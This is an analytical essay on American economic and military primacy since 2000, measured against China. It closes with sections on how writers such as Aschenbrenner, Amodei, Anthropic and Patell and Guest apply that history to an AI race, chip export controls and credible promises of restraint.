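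Exchange rates also affect the market-price figures. According to a Voronoi chart of IMF data, the American share of world output fell to 21.1 per cent in 2011 and then recovered, even though the American economy was growing more slowly than the world's. Between 2020 and 2025, China's output fell from 71 to 64 per cent of America's at market prices, but at purchasing power parity China's lead grew.

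The United States still spends far more on its military than China does, but the ratio has shrunk. The United States spent $954 billion in 2025 and China about $336 billion, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. That is a ratio of 2.8, down from 3.2 a year earlier and about 14 in 2000. American spending fell in 2025 mainly because there was no new military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as American spending. The decline will probably not last, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*.

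### Why Brooks and Wohlforth still saw one superpower

Carriers are a crude measure of the ability to fight far from home. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, compared American and Chinese stocks of 13 kinds of equipment that a country needs to control the open sea, the air and space. China had less than a fifth as much as the United States in eight categories and more than a third as much in only two, military satellites and large surface warships. American equipment was also better. China could not track the 68 American nuclear submarines, while its own 12 were noisy enough for the US Navy to follow in deep water.

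They expected this gap to take decades to close. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built a fleet as advanced as Britain's. Today's weapons are much harder to copy, and the United States and its allies control many of the technologies that go into them.

Brooks and Wohlforth distrusted output as a measure of economic strength, partly because Chinese officials may exaggerate it, so they also looked at profits. Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, American firms earned the largest share of profits in 74 per cent of industries and Chinese firms in 11 per cent. In high technology, American firms earned 53 per cent of profits and Chinese firms 6 per cent. They concluded that the world was still in "partial unipolarity".

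Profits show who owns valuable technology, but they are a poor guide to what a country could produce in a long war. An American company may earn most of the profit from a phone even though the factory and workers that assemble it are in China. China builds about half of the world's merchant ships, and the United States builds hardly any.

### Beckley's net resources

Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, objected to total output for a different reason. A poor, populous country has to use most of what it produces to feed, police and protect its own people, which leaves little for competing abroad. He instead measures net resources, meaning what remains after those needs are met, which he estimates by multiplying total output by output per person. He found that this estimate predicted the results of past wars and disputes involving great powers better than gross measures did.

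At purchasing power parity, China's output in 2025 was 1.34 times America's, but its output per person was only about a third as large. Multiplying the two ratios puts China's net resources at about 44 per cent of America's. This measure is more favourable to the United States than total output, but it also shows a faster relative decline, because the same calculation for 2000 gives China only 2 or 3 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with Beckley's conclusion that the trends mostly favoured the United States. Market-price figures for the years since 2020 support his conclusion better.

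### One great power, two or several

Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, asked how strong a state has to be to count as a great power. Lind took the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 and compared each with the leading state of its time:

| Compared with the leading state | Median great power, 1820–1990 (%) | China, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at purchasing power | 27 | 130 |
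| Output multiplied by output per person | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 48 | 32 |

Lind argues that China can be a superpower without catching up with the United States. The Soviet Union competed for decades with less than half of American output. Lind calls the world bipolar because no third country comes close to these two in both wealth and arms. Japan and Germany have the wealth but not the forces, while India and Russia spend far too little on theirs.

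The threshold is low, since past great powers include Italy and Austria, which could not have challenged Britain for world leadership. Passing it shows only that China is a great power. Lind argues that there are two superpowers because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, and that evidence is strong.

American behaviour also suggests that the United States has a serious competitor. In *The End of the American Era* (2023), a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, Shifrinson pointed out that American officials and experts doubted the country could meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and that Washington was trying to enlist India and Japan against China. He left open whether the world was bipolar or multipolar, because he thought geography and nuclear potential made India and Japan stronger than they looked in the raw numbers.

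Resources are not distributed in a multipolar way, but many political leaders call the world multipolar. Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* lists Emmanuel Macron, Vladimir Putin and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, among them. These leaders may not be talking about resources. Kausikan (2023), in *Polarity Is What States Make of It*, accepted that the United States would stay dominant on most measures and called this "beside the point". A government like India's, which buys Russian oil and trains with the American navy, can choose different partners for different purposes regardless of how resources are distributed.

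Unipolarity has ended if it requires one state to far exceed every other in both military and economic resources, because the United States no longer has that economic lead. China's output passed half of America's at market prices in about 2012. The United States still has the military lead in most of the world, but not near China. Lind thinks the United States would have great difficulty bringing effective force into East Asia during a war, and Brooks and Wohlforth agree that the waters near China are fiercely contested.

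### Resources and results

Some of the disagreement is about what "power" means. Joseph Nye defined it as the ability to influence others "to get the outcome one wants", in a passage quoted by The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009). Brooks and Wohlforth mean the resources a state can draw on. Those resources did not enable the United States to create a lasting government in Afghanistan or stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb.

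People who cite such failures as proof of decline often compare today's results with American resources in the 1990s, when results were also mixed, in Somalia for example. It is fairer to compare similar situations. In 1996 Clinton could send two carriers towards Taiwan at little risk, but today they would have to operate within range of Chinese missiles. In 2025 China's threat to restrict rare earths made Washington suspend an export rule, and it is hard to think of a country that could have done the same in 2000. On this evidence the United States is somewhat less able to get its way, mainly with China.

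### How much decline was unavoidable

A country's share of world output falls whenever the rest of the world grows faster, even if the country makes no mistakes. Between 2000 and 2025 the American economy grew by about 2.1 per cent a year after inflation and the world economy by about 3.5 per cent. Over 25 years, this multiplied American output by 1.68 and world output by 2.36. At those rates the American share would have fallen from 20.4 per cent to 14.5 per cent (20.4 × 1.68 ÷ 2.36), which is almost exactly what happened.

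Now suppose that better decisions had made the American economy grow faster, while every other country grew as it did:

| American growth per year | American output in 2025, compared with the actual level | American share in 2025 (%) | How much of the decline still happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (actual) | The same | 14.5 | All |
| 2.5% | 10% larger | 15.8 | About four-fifths |
| 3.0% | 25% larger | 17.5 | About half |
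| 3.8% | 51% larger | 20.4 | None |

The most plausible alternative is growth of 2.5 per cent, which would have made American output 10 per cent higher. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated in 2018 that the financial crisis had lowered output by about 7 per cent, so the 10 per cent figure also allows for some cost from the wars. With that growth, about four-fifths of the decline in the American share of world output would still have happened. The real proportion may be higher, because the crisis slowed other countries too. Japan and Italy each lost about half of their share over the same period, while the United States lost a little over a quarter.

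China's exceptional growth explains roughly two-fifths of the fall. If China had grown only as fast as other countries outside the United States, the American share would now be about 17 per cent. India and other poorer countries account for much of the rest, though none of them came close to replacing the United States as the largest economy.

### The crisis, the wars and the retreat

The financial crisis of 2008 did more harm to America's reputation than to its relative economic size, since Europe recovered more slowly. Josep Borrell, when he was the European Union's foreign policy chief, dated the start of "complex multipolarity" to that year. Many Chinese officials concluded that the American model was failing, and Beijing became more assertive over the next few years.

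The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost roughly 1 per cent of US output over two decades. They probably weakened American primacy more by occupying the army and several presidents while China's share of world output nearly doubled, from 6.7 per cent in 2000 to 12.7 per cent in 2010. They also made voters wary of new commitments.

Domestic division has had little visible effect on American growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) reports that growth slowed to an annual rate of 0.5 per cent at the end of 2025, when a government shutdown cut public spending, but that effect was temporary. Division did more damage to the credibility of American promises. Iran, for example, made a nuclear agreement with one president, and the next one abandoned it.

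The United States chose to retreat from some of its commitments. In January 2017 Trump withdrew the country from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with 11 other countries that Obama had promoted partly to limit China's influence. The withdrawals from international bodies and the quarrels with allies since 2025 went further. They did little to reduce American output or the number of American weapons, but they made both harder to use. Brooks and Wohlforth had expected partial unipolarity to last for decades only if the United States kept its alliances.

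### Why Washington helped China grow

In 1992 Pentagon planners wanted to prevent the rise of a new rival. In 2000 Congress made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, by 237 votes to 197 in the House, and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001.

Chinese goods already faced low American tariffs, but the president had to renew those terms every year and Congress could object. So Clinton argued that the United States was giving up almost nothing, while China would have to open its market to American goods. He also expected trade and the internet to weaken the Communist Party's control over people's lives. George W. Bush's officials hoped that a richer China would help maintain an order it profited from. American companies lobbied hard for the deal. If Washington had refused, Europe and Japan would still have traded with China.

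China also looked too weak to worry about. American output in 2000 was roughly eight times China's at market prices, according to DataHub's *How the world economy reshuffled between 2000 and 2023*. Trade would bring profits within a few years, while any danger would come decades later, under other presidents. During the Cold War the United States had restricted what its companies could sell to the Soviet Union. Without a rival in the 1990s, it had less reason to ask which countries its trade was enriching. But a rival does not always make a government more careful, since the Soviet threat had also led Washington to befriend China in the 1970s.

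Critics attacked both the forecast and the results. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who went on to serve in the Biden administration, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that Washington had overestimated its ability to change China. The political scientist John Mearsheimer said engagement may have been the worst strategic mistake any country had made in recent history. The economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports destroyed 2 million to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. Defenders reply that political reform was never the policy's main purpose, and that Americans got cheaper goods and some Chinese help on matters such as North Korea.

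The political forecast was clearly wrong, since the Communist Party's control is tighter now than in 2000. But keeping China out of the WTO may not have prevented it from becoming a rival. Lind puts Chinese growth at about 10 per cent a year from 1979 to 2018, and it was already that fast before China joined. If exclusion had cut growth by two percentage points a year for ten years, China's economy would now be about a sixth smaller, but still larger than America's at purchasing power parity. Much tighter restrictions might have done more, though few allies would have joined them. Washington had more control over how it managed the risk, but it responded slowly to Chinese subsidies and to pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, and did little for the American towns that lost their factories.

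### American standing in late 2026

The Trump administration published its latest National Security Strategy in late 2025. According to SIPRI, two of its main goals are keeping American military dominance in the Western Hemisphere and deterring China in Asia and the Pacific. In the strategy, the administration rejects global domination as an American aim and asks allies to do more for their own defence. But it keeps the aim of stopping other powers from dominating important regions, an aim Cheney had published in 1993.

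American conduct has been less modest than that suggests. The strategy gave the Middle East a lower priority, yet within three months the United States was at war with Iran. American forces could still bomb a distant country without any rival fighting to stop them, but they could not prevent Iran from nearly halting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

In *The Multipolar Mirage* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Lind again described the United States and China as the only great powers. China's share of world output is still rising relative to that of the United States, but at less than half the pace of the 2010s. In forecasts reproduced by Sanyal and colleagues, the American share falls from 14.6 per cent in 2025 to 13.9 per cent in 2030, while China's rises from 19.6 to 20.4 per cent. India's share is forecast to grow by more than China's, from 8.2 to 9.7 per cent.

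## What writers on AI take from the period

The American economic lead of the 1990s lasted about 25 years. Some writers on AI expect advanced AI to give the United States a new lead, and hope this one will last. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both phrases as evidence that China and Russia have good reason to fear an American AI project.

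### The Gulf War as a measure of a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the period most directly in Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to the coalition's in the Gulf War, when he thinks its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet by his count the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

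Biddle's research weakens this comparison by suggesting that better technology won the Gulf War so easily only because Iraqi forces made serious errors. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would improve planning and tactics as well as weapons. If so, Biddle's emphasis on skill would make a lead in AI look more dangerous, but the Gulf War offers no way to estimate how much more.

Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to impose safety rules on other countries, as he believes it did with nuclear weapons. The United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for a nonproliferation regime "ultimately underwritten by American military power", and he calls this the only approach that has worked. American power did help limit the spread of nuclear weapons, most clearly in Iraq after 1991. But the Soviet Union also wanted the NPT in the 1960s,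 and Russia worked with the United States to make it permanent in 1995. The precedent he cites therefore depended on cooperation between rivals, although he dismisses a safety treaty with China as fanciful.

### Chip controls and a lasting lead

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), argued that export controls on chips could determine whether the world became bipolar or unipolar. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get them, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If export controls kept the chips out of China, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn this temporary lead into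 a "durable advantage", though Amodei said it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last. He doubted that smuggling could supply enough chips, since it is much easier to hide $1 billion of trade than $100 billion.

The plan relies on Washington to protect its lead for years, but Washington did not do so in 2000, when it made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see the recent loosening of chip export controls, including Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

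### Whether a lead helps safety

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that AI would be safer if the United States and its allies had a large lead. It estimates that they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed loopholes in the chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their answers. Anthropic expects that in a close race companies would release models without careful testing and governments would put off regulation for fear of falling behind. It also thinks talks with China about safety will go best while the United States is far ahead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it also has a commercial interest in this policy.

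Aschenbrenner similarly argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to check that its AI systems were safe and still be ahead, but that a two-month lead would leave it no margin.

American conduct in the 1990s supports the claim that a lead creates slack. The Pentagon could put off buying weapons for years, and George H. W. Bush could cut tactical nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. But the lead also made it easier for Washington to get agreements and to abandon them. Yeltsin signed an agreement with NATO from a position of weakness, and it did not prevent a later confrontation. Washington left the ABM Treaty when Russia was too poor to respond.

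Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes an American government would use its lead to improve safety. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race, much of it from technology companies, could start one.

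They see three dangers in such a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI they had built. The third danger has no parallel in the 1990s. American missiles and aircraft had no goals of their own, so a bigger military lead did not make them harder for Washington to control.

### Balancing and Afghanistan

Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls Amodei's strategy of a democratic coalition fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Critics of the strategy also argue from history that dominance provokes other states to balance against it. They add that technological superiority did not bring victory in Afghanistan, because governments fight most wars with limited resources and political will.

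No group of major powers formed an alliance against the United States in the 1990s, so the decade is weak evidence that states balance against a dominant power. Paul's explanation was that none of them feared for its own survival. An American lead in AI that threatened to make their nuclear weapons useless would give them reason to, so the critics could still be right about AI.

Afghanistan shows that a powerful state can fail to govern a country it has conquered. But the Taliban were quickly overthrown in 2001, so that failure would not reassure a government afraid of being overthrown itself.

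### How a leader could promise restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could calm other governments' fears that AI will give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. They are unsure that AI could provide such a lead, but fear of it might be enough to make other governments attack. They call the worst outcome "trampling", which means using the advantage to end another country's existence as a state. By restraint they mean a credible commitment not to trample other countries, even with the power to do so.

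Writers on AI identify two main problems. Power may shift, so a penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

One way to make a promise believable is a costly signal, an action whose cost tells others something about a government's intentions or changes what it would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

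| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models follow published rules | An aggressive government would pay it too |
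| Instalment cost | In the future, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Valuable assets left with a third party | The gains from trampling could exceed the value of the assets |

Their model shows why the timing of the loss matters. Suppose an aggressive government would gain *V* by trampling a rival and lose *m* for breaking its promise. It gets *V* − *m* if it tramples the rival and zero if it keeps its word, so it will keep its word only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Now suppose it has already lost *m*, whatever it does next. It ends up with *V* − *m* if it tramples the rival and −*m* if it does not, so trampling leaves it better off by *V*, however large *m* is. An aggressive government would therefore accept the loss to look peaceful until it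 was strong enough to attack.

Reducible costs avoid this problem because they work like a deposit that the government loses only if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

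Patell and Guest call a stronger method a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of trampling altogether. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators insist. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check every known system and satisfy themselves that there were no secret ones. Even a system that passed these checks might invent something with military uses during ordinary research, or help build a successor without the same limits.

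One paper on AI concludes that reassurance would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to trample them. It would be easier if they were unsure, or if they expected to catch up, since the United States would then have to keep its promise only until they did. The paper also suggests more practical steps, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes. But Congress authorised the Iraq war by large majorities, so a rival could not count on it to prevent another war.

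### The Iran agreement as a test

In the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, only Iran's promise had a strong penalty behind it. Patell and Guest cite the agreement's "snapback" rule as a precedent for automatic punishment. If a member of the agreement reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the rule to bring back UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025.

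Iran had no similar way to punish the United States. Washington risked little besides its reputation if it broke its promise to lift sanctions, so this was a case of tying hands with a small penalty. Obama intended to keep the promise, but Trump broke it in 2018. The change in intentions was enough, without any great shift in power. Changes in both power and intentions undermined the Western assurances to Moscow in 1990, as Soviet power collapsed and new leaders took office in Washington.

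A reducible cost might have protected Iran better. Washington could have deposited money abroad that would go to Iran if the United States restored its sanctions without cause. But the two sides would have needed a judge they both trusted to decide whether the United States had cause, and Congress would almost certainly have refused to provide the money. It had been unwilling to pay even for North Korea's fuel oil in the 1990s. A president may be unable to win approval for a penalty large enough to bind a successor.

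### Where the comparison breaks down

People who expect AI to create a unipolar world disagree about whether the world was unipolar in 2000. It was in the usual sense, since the United States had no serious rival and did much to police the world, although it was not a world government. But the United States could not safely have used force to make China abandon a major AI project, had there been one. China had nuclear weapons, and Russia might have felt threatened enough to use its own. In these forecasts, a unipolar world is one where a single state or coalition has something close to a monopoly on military force.

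Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and producing vast numbers of interceptors. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods. If Aschenbrenner is right, American conduct after 1991 is a poor guide to how a country leading in AI would treat other great powers, because fear of nuclear retaliation always limited what Washington could do to Russia or China.

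A lead in AI might also grow by itself, whereas after 1991 many poorer countries grew faster than the United States, partly by adopting existing technology. If two countries' AI systems improve at the same steady percentage rate and one country is a year behind, the leader's systems will always be better by the same proportion. But if AI speeds up AI research, progress accelerates, and the same one-year delay produces a growing proportional gap. Anthropic adds that the country with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods sooner.

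Copying and theft can shrink the American lead in AI. Amodei judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to matching American models that were only 7 to 10 months older. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the leading American systems unless the companies building them greatly improved their security.

In the 1990s the American government commanded the forces that gave it its lead, but private companies now build the most advanced AI. Elections and votes in Congress, which eventually changed policy on Iraq, have less direct power over a company. Foreign governments may see little difference between these companies and the American state. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as evidence of American state power. The Pentagon has also signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A president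 who promised restraint would therefore have to convince rivals that the promise covered these companies too.

Rivals could act before the United States gains a decisive lead in AI. It became dominant in 1991 because the Soviet Union collapsed, which left other countries no chance to prevent it. A lead in AI would depend on huge data centres that rivals could watch being built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence risks war unless rivals fail to understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or rivals believe they can win. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide such a project. Rivals who thought they could win would have to be close behind, so the United States could not count on winning. A worried rival might use conventional weapons or cyberattacks and hope to keep the war limited.

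Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

American decisions about preventive war suggest that the likely retaliation matters a great deal. Washington attacked Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025 but held back from North Korea in 1994, when Seoul was within range of the North's artillery. China would face far worse retaliation if it bombed American data centres. Cyber sabotage would be less risky, so China might try it even if it felt much less threatened.
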